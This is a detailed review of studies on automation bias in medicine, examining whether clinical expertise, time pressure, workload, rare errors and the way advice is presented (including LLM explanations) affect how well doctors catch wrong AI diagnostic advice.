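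Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were certified radiologists, and three were certified neuroradiologists. Each group made 30 ratings of the falsely marked places. Without the program, the residents rated an aneurysm as certainly absent in 19 of the 30. With it, they did so in seven, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The certified radiologists' count of "certainly absent" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The neuroradiologists' count was 19 both with and without the program.

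Without AI, the three groups rated these places similarly, so a lower starting point can't explain the residents' shift. This makes the study better evidence than the mammography experiment that experts resist wrong advice. But residents and neuroradiologists may have given the same rating for different reasons. A neuroradiologist may recognise a vessel loop and dismiss it, while a resident may rate the same place as normal because they noticed nothing there. When the program marks it, the resident would then lack the knowledge to dismiss the mark. Consistent with this, most of the ratings that rose with AI were for places the reader had confidently called normal without it.

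Each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could change the result. The study also tested only false alarms, which are easier to check than omissions because the program shows the reader where to look. Many readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the program to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. Even the neuroradiologists spent 23% less time on each scan with the program. They may have searched less thoroughly in places it had not marked. If so, their resistance to false alarms is little evidence that they would catch an aneurysm the program missed.

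Experts who recognise a false alarm may still act on it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

### Students compared with practitioners

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians diagnosed middle-ear infections in children. Participants classified 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or showing fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with probabilities from an invented AI, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

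The first two results columns in the table cover the three photographs with wrong advice. The last two are estimates based on the ratios that Hedman and colleagues published for each group.

| Experience | Correct alone | Correct after wrong advice | Right first answers given up after wrong advice | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 58% | 48% |
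| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 55% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 52% | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 47% | 60% |

Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", but these physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's. The claim seems to rest on the group's score of 0.9 on an index of automation bias, which divides the number of right answers people gave up by the number they kept. A score below 1 means only that they kept more right answers than they gave up.

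The most experienced physicians were 21 points more accurate than the students before receiving wrong advice and 19 points more accurate after it. Nearly all of their advantage after the advice came from already knowing more about eardrums. They did use the advice somewhat better, giving up fewer right answers and correcting more wrong ones, so they were not just less willing than the students to change their answers.

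Across all participants, wrong advice overturned 174 of 322 right first answers, or 54%, far above the 14% for Küper's dermatologists and the 35% in Chanda's experiment. The three photographs were unusually difficult, which probably raised the figure, because people give up uncertain answers more easily. Some participants would also have changed their minds anyway, since they switched from a right first answer to a wrong one 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with them.

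A study of X-rays provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. Each participant judged whether three examinations of an arm or hand showed an abnormality, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict. The AI was a real system that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

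When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the two groups gained almost equally, by 13.0 and 14.7 points. Students said the AI's verdict changed their minds in 33% of cases, and radiographers in 19%. The radiographers apparently got a similar benefit from fewer changes of mind, as would be expected if they were better at judging the advice. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the figures for wrong advice are based on only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers.

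### Primary care physicians who seemed to resist

The most favourable evidence for expertise comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues), a study of 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The laypeople decided whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten. The physicians and medical students had a harder task. They also saw 12 photographs each, but had to type in up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. Four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, appeared most often, along with 30 others. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

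The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four forms of advice. One was only a diagnosis with a confidence score. The others added a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by an LLM. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the LLM had to justify it even when it was wrong.

Across all kinds of advice, the laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. With LLM explanations, they gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only the diagnosis, they gained 8.6 points and lost 14.6. Their accuracy rose overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

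The physicians' results were very different. Their first-listed diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever form the advice took. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

Xu and colleagues compared physicians with medical students, who did the same task, because laypeople did a different one. They called a participant "deferential" if that person answered correctly only on images where the AI was also correct. After adjustment for other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

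In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study (Zewe), Xu says that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. Laypeople may use the same explanation to form their initial opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians in this experiment usually had the wrong diagnosis in mind.

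### What the physicians had left to lose

The physicians had only a single photograph for each case, with no patient history and no chance to examine the skin, so their unaided accuracy of 11.5% doesn't mean they were bad doctors. But accuracy that low makes it hard to test the claim that they were resilient to wrong advice. Even if they had abandoned every right answer after wrong advice, their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11.5 points, while the laypeople's could have fallen by about 70.

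There were also few right answers for wrong advice to overturn. Only physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a first judgement to abandon. If they made up half of the 153 physicians, they faced roughly 190 cases with wrong advice. At 11.5% accuracy, their first answers would have been right in only about 22 of those cases.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose people are right alone in a share *p* of cases, and follow conflicting advice in a share *f* of cases, whether it is right or wrong. Then:

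gain from right advice = (1 − p) × f

loss from wrong advice = p × f

The physicians gained 21.5 points on average, almost entirely from the 79% of cases with right advice, so they gained about 27 points in those cases. With *p* at 0.115, *f* must be about 0.31. If the physicians had followed wrong advice just as readily, they would have lost 0.115 × 0.31, or about 3.5 points. A study of this size could easily miss a loss that small. Laypeople who followed wrong advice at the same rate would have lost 0.70 × 0.31, or about 21 points, which is almost exactly what they lost with LLM explanations.

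The calculation is rough because it assumes that people were as accurate alone on the images the AI got wrong as on the others. The results are compatible with physicians following wrong advice as readily as right advice, but they don't prove it. The preprint includes images on which physicians followed the AI to a wrong answer. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has been misled, but their accuracy stays the same. A better measure of resistance would be how often physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis as their own, whether or not they had been right before.

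The comparison with medical students has a related weakness. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice. One who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of getting them all wrong, and so could be labeled deferential without ever deferring. If the students knew less about skin disease than the physicians, more of them would be labeled deferential for that reason alone.

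The physicians also failed to use much of the good advice. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in about 79% of cases instead of 33%. Some included the AI's answer lower on their lists, since the correct diagnosis was among their three in about 60% of cases. Part of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may still have been reluctance to accept any advice. The study therefore supports only the narrow claim that wrong advice did little measurable harm on a task where physicians seldom knew the answer. It can't show whether wrong advice would have led them to abandon diagnoses they could make themselves.

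### When the AI answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In the human-first condition, participants answered before seeing it. In the AI-first condition, they saw the advice with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first condition, the largest increase for any form of advice. Among laypeople, the average increase was 8.4 points.

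Whether the AI answered first made no statistically significant difference to physicians' deference in any of the preprint's comparisons, and it did not affect final accuracy in either group. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to about four people. The university's own account, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nevertheless says physicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when the AI answered first, and presents this as the weak point in their resilience.

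There is good reason to expect an order effect, because people who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. These data fit that idea but are too few to confirm it. If the effect is real, it limits how much experience can help, because physicians can't catch an error with knowledge they don't apply to the case.

### Years, skill and knowledge of AI

In these studies, "expertise" can mean years in practice, skill at the exact task, or knowledge of how AI systems fail. One person may have plenty of one and little of another. Xu's physicians had practised for six years on average and would ordinarily count as experts, but they had little skill at naming a skin disease from one photograph.

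Years in practice are the easiest measure of expertise to record, and the mammography and ear-infection studies both grouped people by experience. In both, the more experienced groups did better under wrong advice. But years may be only a proxy for skill, and Hedman and colleagues caution that a long career does not necessarily include much practice with eardrums. The preprint shows no steady trend with experience, although Columbia DBMI writes that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with participants who had one to three years of medical experience, the deferential share was 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but only four points lower among those with five to ten years and three points lower among those with more than 20. Either of the two smaller differences could be due to chance.

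There is better evidence that skill at the exact task protects against wrong advice. In the same analysis, participants with more knowledge of skin disease had a deferential share 7.3 points lower than the others, even after adjustment for years of experience and for whether they were physicians or students. Among physicians alone, the difference was similar in size but could be due to chance. In the aneurysm study, false alarms sharply shifted the residents' ratings but did not change the neuroradiologists'. In Gaube's study, radiologists were also less likely than other physicians to fail on both X-rays with inaccurate advice.

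Skill seems to help mainly because skilled people more often have the right answer before they see the advice. The eardrum study shows this most clearly, because it recorded a first judgement and gave every group the same photographs. Skilled people also seem to judge advice somewhat better, but that advantage is smaller and less certain. Neither advantage fully protects them, since Hedman's most experienced physicians gave up nearly half of their right answers when the AI disagreed.

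The evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice is weakest for knowledge of how AI fails. In Qazi's trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had been trained in AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training helped at all. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and can't establish how large the harm is. Seeing an AI fail doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In Rainey's study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale among both students and radiographers, yet the students still changed their minds more often.

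A willingness to question an answer that seems right may also help, separately from medical knowledge. Xu and colleagues gave participants a short test of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a whole loaf on day 40, and participants had to work out when it covered half the loaf. (The tempting answer is day 20, but the right one is day 39.) Among physicians and students together, each extra point on the test was associated with a deferential share 4.4 percentage points lower, and among physicians alone, 6.8 points lower. This is a correlation, and people who do well on such puzzles may also be better at diagnosis. None of these experiments used advice written deliberately to steer physicians, so they don't show whether experience helps against it.

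### Why advice misleads the people it helps most

Xu says in Zewe's article that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray. In the aneurysm study, for example, residents found 100% of aneurysms with the program, up from 69% without it, while the specialists had little room to improve. But the share of aneurysm-free patients whom the residents correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although that drop could be due to chance.

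The laypeople in Xu's study also fit the pattern. Those classed as deferential were right in 65.8% of cases without AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. After adjustment, the deferential group gained about nine percentage points from the AI and the others about four. The classification method partly explains this result, because people who know less are more likely to get every image with wrong advice wrong and so be classed as deferential.

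The lack of knowledge that makes people need help often also leaves them unable to check it. A resident who can't tell an aneurysm from a vessel loop will miss real aneurysms when working alone and accept false ones from the program. When the AI disagrees with people in this position, they have little to judge it by except its general reputation and how convincing it sounds. The pattern has exceptions. Hedman's students gave up more right answers than experienced physicians did, but they also made less use of right advice, and in another experiment the able students lost most from wrong explanations.

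Deferring to the AI can be sensible for the person who does it. Xu's laypeople were right about 70% of the time alone and the AI was right 83% of the time, so they would have scored higher by copying it on every image. The physicians would have gained much more by doing the same. But a person who always copies the AI catches none of its errors. As AI systems overtake doctors on more tasks, more doctors will face this trade-off, including some with long experience.

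## Do time pressure, workload and rare errors make detection worse?

Even a doctor who knows enough to catch an error needs time to look for it, and pathologists often have little. They could measure the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample quite accurately by counting, but that is too slow for routine work, so they usually estimate it at a glance.

### Pathologists against a ten-second countdown

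Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affects this task. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real image-analysis model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made errors of varying size on the rest.

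A laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells in a sample for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one, even though the AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. These 38 negative consultations made up 7% of all estimates made with AI, within the 6% to 11% range in Goddard's review.

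Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent: there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But in those cases the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and with only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, a few extreme estimates could account for it.

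The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is firmer, because it draws on all the estimates. In a statistical model, each final estimate was a weighted mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With it, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. If the AI's estimate was 20 points higher, the expert's final estimate tended to be about 8 points higher without time pressure and nearly 10 points higher with it. A separate comparison, using a variant of the weight of advice, also showed greater reliance under time pressure.

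Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but it did not affect the AI's estimates. With the AI's help, the experts' error rose by only half a point. Hasty first estimates are also noisier, which could lower their weight in the model even if the experts trusted the AI no more than before.

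The study had few participants, all from one professional network. The countdown on every image also kept them from spending longer on difficult ones. In a real laboratory, time pressure comes from the number of samples waiting, and pathologists can spend longer on a difficult sample if they hurry through the others.

### Why haste might increase reliance

The usual explanation is that checking advice takes effort and accepting it takes almost none, so people who are short of time check less. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, observed this in people searching a simulated medical image for target letters. Participants searched less when they were hurried or had an automated aid. Time pressure made them worse at the task when they worked alone, but not when they had the highly reliable aid. Even with its help, they always did worse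 than the aid would have done by itself.

Time pressure can improve results if the aid is good enough. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it did. When hurried, they followed the aid and matched or beat its performance. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task also depended more on automation when they were hurried.

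These results show that hurried people follow advice more, but not necessarily that they accept more errors. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) examined both. In the study, 129 members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

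Participants changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after two seconds of viewing, compared with 14.8% after ten. Seeing a wrong verdict from the system lowered their accuracy by 44% of its initial level after two seconds and by 31% after ten, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference could be due to chance. The photographs disappeared before the verdict was shown, so participants could not look again. The experiment therefore tested how haste weakens a first judgement more than how it shortens checking. Participants switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases when their first answer was a guess, and in 7% when they were sure of it.

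Other results are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied less on automation under time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because people missed more targets. The automated aid didn't help, and participants were slightly more accurate without it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people over-relied more when the AI's suggestion came first than with other kinds of assistance, but only under time pressure. The effect of time pressure probably depends on the task, how good the aid is and when people see its advice. Rosbach's experiment tested this effect on medical experts using AI, but most of the other evidence comes from tasks involving letters, faces, suitcases and drone images.

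### Harder prescriptions, but no more errors

A heavy workload might reduce checking in the same way as a deadline. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, tested this with 120 medical students in their last two years of study. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one drug that would be dangerous for them. The prescribing software gave correct alerts, wrong alerts or none. When the alerts were wrong, the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead.

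The researchers varied the workload in two ways. Some lists had three drugs, while others had eight and came with more information about the patient to consider. In some of the shorter scenarios, the software also interrupted the students and made them calculate a dose before they could continue.

| | Three drugs | Three drugs with interruption | Eight drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug, no alerts | 46% | 55% | 48% |
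| Missed the dangerous drug, wrong alerts | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Left out a safe drug after a false alert | 69% | 60% | 64% |

Wrong alerts made students much worse at detecting errors, but neither longer lists nor interruptions measurably increased this effect. This may be because students missed so many errors in the easiest condition that they had little room to do worse.

The students could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to trust it over an alert if the two disagreed. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, examined how they used it. Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27% when alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Students who made errors spent a smaller share of their time reading. Even when students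 looked up a drug that had triggered a false alert, 46% left the drug out.

Longer lists also reduced the share of time students spent reading the reference, from 34% to 20%. The longer lists took about twice as long to complete, so students spent roughly a minute on the reference whether they had three drugs to check or eight.

Another analysis of the experiment found that students who missed the dangerous drug experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. If overload had caused the errors, their load should have been higher. The students who caught errors may have felt a higher load because they did the checking themselves, while the others left it to the software. If that is right, giving clinicians less to do won't by itself make them check more. But the participants were students with no deadline, so the experiment does not show how a busy ward affects qualified doctors.

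### What physicians looked at

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) observed how qualified physicians checked advice in a more realistic setting. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own. For two of the six patients, at least one recommended dose was unsafe because it was far too high or too low.

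The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the physician only asked for a second opinion. Including those cases is generous, because physicians had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice.

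Special glasses tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians. Their eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). Nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself, and few to the four kinds of explanation displayed with it. The physicians apparently noticed that something was wrong with the dose, but they looked back at the chart, the monitor or the patient no more often than after safe advice.

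They may not have needed to return to the chart, because they had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, and the unsafe doses were so extreme that comparing the two numbers would often have been enough. A smaller error might be noticeable only to someone who checked the chart again.

It is unclear whether the extra attention led physicians to reject the advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between how often physicians looked at the screen and how far their doses moved towards the AI's, but with only 19 participants they could have missed a moderate one. Advice that physicians rejected could also still influence them. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much weight physicians gave to safe and unsafe recommendations, so a physician could refuse an excessive dose and still prescribe more of the drug than they had first intended.

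The 83% is probably close to a best case, because the physicians had no time pressure, gave their own judgement first and faced very large errors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made detection look better than it would be in practice, and that the simulation lacked the competing demands of a real intensive care unit.

### When there is seldom anything to find

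One in three recommendations in the sepsis simulation was unsafe. A hospital would be unlikely to use an AI that erred so often, but rarer errors may be harder to catch. Psychologists who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, have found that people tend to miss rare signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the doctor moves on. More recent experiments therefore study how people search still images for rare targets.

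*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives the common explanation that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, often before looking where the target is. Yet telling people to take their time may not solve the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

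The effect also appears in radiologists' daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later session, where half the cases had cancer. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in another medical search task, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

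None of these experiments involved advice from an AI, but *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) did. Three breast radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They read each mammogram without AI and, after a six-week break, again with it. The table compares their decisions with those of the radiologists who originally read the same mammograms in normal screening, where cancer is rare.

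| | Women with cancer recalled for tests | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists in the study gradually realised how common cancer was and became more inclined to suspect it. The original readers were different people who knew more about the patients, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. The AI, which had been set up for normal screening, made the study's radiologists more cautious about flagging possible cancer. With its help they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also read faster, at 13 seconds per examination instead of 21.

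The study shows that AI can lead radiologists to dismiss a correct suspicion, but not what happens when its errors are rare. The AI failed to flag 118 of the 379 cancers, so about one in four of the mammograms it left unflagged showed cancer. In ordinary screening, about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. At four in 1,000, and with the same AI accuracy, only about one unflagged mammogram in 770 would show cancer. Radiologists who seldom find cancer on unflagged mammograms might well search them less thoroughly.

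This prediction is an inference from research on rare cancers and other rare targets. None of the experiments above varied only the AI's error rate while physicians checked its advice. The inference seems stronger for image readers, who must search for something the AI has overlooked, than for physicians assessing an LLM's diagnosis, who may form a view of the whole case anyway. If it holds, many experiments on wrong advice overestimate how well physicians would catch errors in practice, because between an eighth and a half of the advice in those experiments was wrong.

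### Fewer errors to learn from

Rare errors also give the person checking less chance to learn where an AI fails. Suppose a physician checks 1,000 AI recommendations a month, and one in ten of the AI's errors is a wrong dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The fewer errors the AI makes, the fewer of these wrong doses the physician has to learn from.

| AI accuracy | Errors | Wrong doses for kidney patients | Checking time per error |
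|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 a month | 10 a month | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 10 a month | 1 a month | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 a month | 1 in ten months | About 17 hours |

An attentive physician could soon learn to take extra care with kidney patients when using the least accurate system, but might go most of a year without seeing such an error from the most accurate one. The physician would learn from that error only by noticing it or hearing about it later. Until then, a missed error looks like good advice and adds to the physician's confidence in the system.

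Patients can still be better off with the more accurate system. If the physician catches 70 of the 100 errors at 90% accuracy but only four of the ten at 99%, the number missed falls from 30 a month to six. But the share of errors the physician catches has also fallen, from 70% to 40%. If a faulty update pushed the system back to 100 errors a month, the physician would at first miss 60, twice as many as before the system improved.

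## How does the way advice is presented change detection?

A hospital has little control over how often its AI is wrong, but someone has to decide how to present the advice. It can be shown with or without reasons, with or without a confidence level, before or after the doctor makes their own judgement, and attributed to an AI or a specialist. Each choice could make wrong advice easier or harder to catch.

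Regulators have mostly hoped that explanations will help users judge AI advice. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. On this view, doctors who know why an AI recommends a drug can better decide whether to prescribe it.

### Explaining right and wrong prescriptions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this view on 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years. For each of 15 written patient cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be correct. They then saw a recommendation from the LLM GPT-4o and divided the points again, under a payment rule that rewarded honest probabilities. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. The students had averaged 62% without help on a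 similar test beforehand.

Some students were randomly assigned to see an explanation with each recommendation. The table shows the average probability that students gave the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised the students' scores by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered them by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Since the advice was right almost three times as often as it was wrong, the students gained 3.3 points overall.

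Wrong recommendations caused much of the harm even without an explanation. Students who had favoured the correct drug before the AI recommended a wrong one gave the correct drug an average of only 35.7% after a bare recommendation, and 21.3% after one with an explanation. Explanations had about as large an effect when the AI was right. Among students who had started with the wrong drug, adding an explanation to a correct recommendation raised the figure for the correct drug by 13.9 points.

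Explanations also made students surer of their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. After wrong advice, their average certainty rose from 0.84 to 0.89 on an index where 0.2 means confidence spread evenly over the five drugs and 1 means complete certainty. A doctor who feels certain has less reason to order another test or call a colleague, either of which might expose the error.

Khanna and colleagues grouped students by how accurate their first answers were and how confident they were in them. Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students whose first answers were accurate but less confident. These students gave the correct drug 22.4% of the time without an explanation and 10.0% with one. They gained only 3.6 points from explanations of right advice, so explanations left them slightly worse off overall. Students who were inaccurate but confident gained 14.9 points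 from explanations when the advice was right and lost 3.7 when it was wrong.

This contrast partly reflects how far each group's accuracy could fall. The inaccurate but confident participants gave the correct drug only 8.6% of the time after wrong advice without an explanation, so their accuracy could not have dropped by 12 points. According to the paper's regression, the extra harm to more capable participants could also be due to chance.

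### Why wrong reasons can be convincing

Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to how an LLM produces its reasons. It generates an explanation to fit its answer, without access to the truth, so the explanation is just as fluent when the answer is wrong. People tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure, and the paper cites Graeber and colleagues (2024) on how these signs help listeners judge an explanation. A student who judges an LLM's explanation in the same way will take its fluency as evidence that the answer is right.

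The paper expresses this in a model of how a reader's belief in the recommended drug should change. With the numbers from the experiment, it comes to:

new odds = old odds × 10.8 × e^(λq)

The 10.8 is the value of the recommendation without an explanation. If an AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four drugs, it is 10.8 times as likely to recommend a drug when that drug is correct as when it is not. In the last factor, *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader.

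Suppose a student initially thinks the recommended drug has a 30% chance of being correct. The recommendation alone should raise that to 82%. If the explanation then doubles the odds, the chance rises to 90%, which leaves 10% for all the other drugs instead of 18%. The added confidence helps if the AI is right but hurts if another drug is correct.

The results fit the model fairly well. Explanations roughly doubled the average odds that students assigned to the correct drug when the advice was right, and cut those odds by almost 40% when it was wrong. If explanations were equally persuasive in both cases, the cut should be about half, or somewhat less because students had left some of their points on other wrong drugs.

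However, the equal persuasiveness of explanations for right and wrong answers is an assumption of the model, and LLMs don't necessarily meet it. An LLM works from the patient's case as well as its own answer, and a wrong answer usually fits the case less well than the right one. An explanation for a wrong answer may have to leave out a test result that doesn't fit or misstate a fact. It can read as smoothly as an explanation for the right answer and still make a weaker argument, which a reader who compares it with the case may notice.

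Some explanations show where an AI found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence, so the reader has no argument to compare. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without it. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the AI had used improved their accuracy only slightly.

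### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience in medicine, to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without an LLM, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats, including whatever errors the model had made.

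The three formats were a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, the ranges for following advice depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format | LLM's diagnosis right | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no LLM |
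|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. The radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 20% to 37% with the list. But they also rejected them about 70% of the time with the short answer, which included hardly any reasoning. The step-by-step format's advantage over the short answer was that the radiologists followed right diagnoses more often.

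GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format, on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the short answer and 13 for the first item on the list. Each case accounts for five points of accuracy. If 90% of radiologists follow a right diagnosis, and none would have found it after wrong advice, one extra right diagnosis raises a group's accuracy by 4.5 points. If half would have found it despite wrong advice, the gain is two points. The better advice could therefore explain between a quarter and two-thirds of the step-by-step format's 7.2-point lead over the short answer. Against the list, the three extra right diagnoses could raise accuracy by as much as 13.5 points, more than the whole 9.7-point lead.

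Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways and got conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the LLM's diagnosis and explanation were right. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer.

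The percentages in the second check correspond to only eight of the 20 cases. Radiologists got nearly all of them right, so the LLM was probably right on most or all of them too. This suggests that format matters little when the advice is good, but the check can't show much about how well radiologists catch errors.

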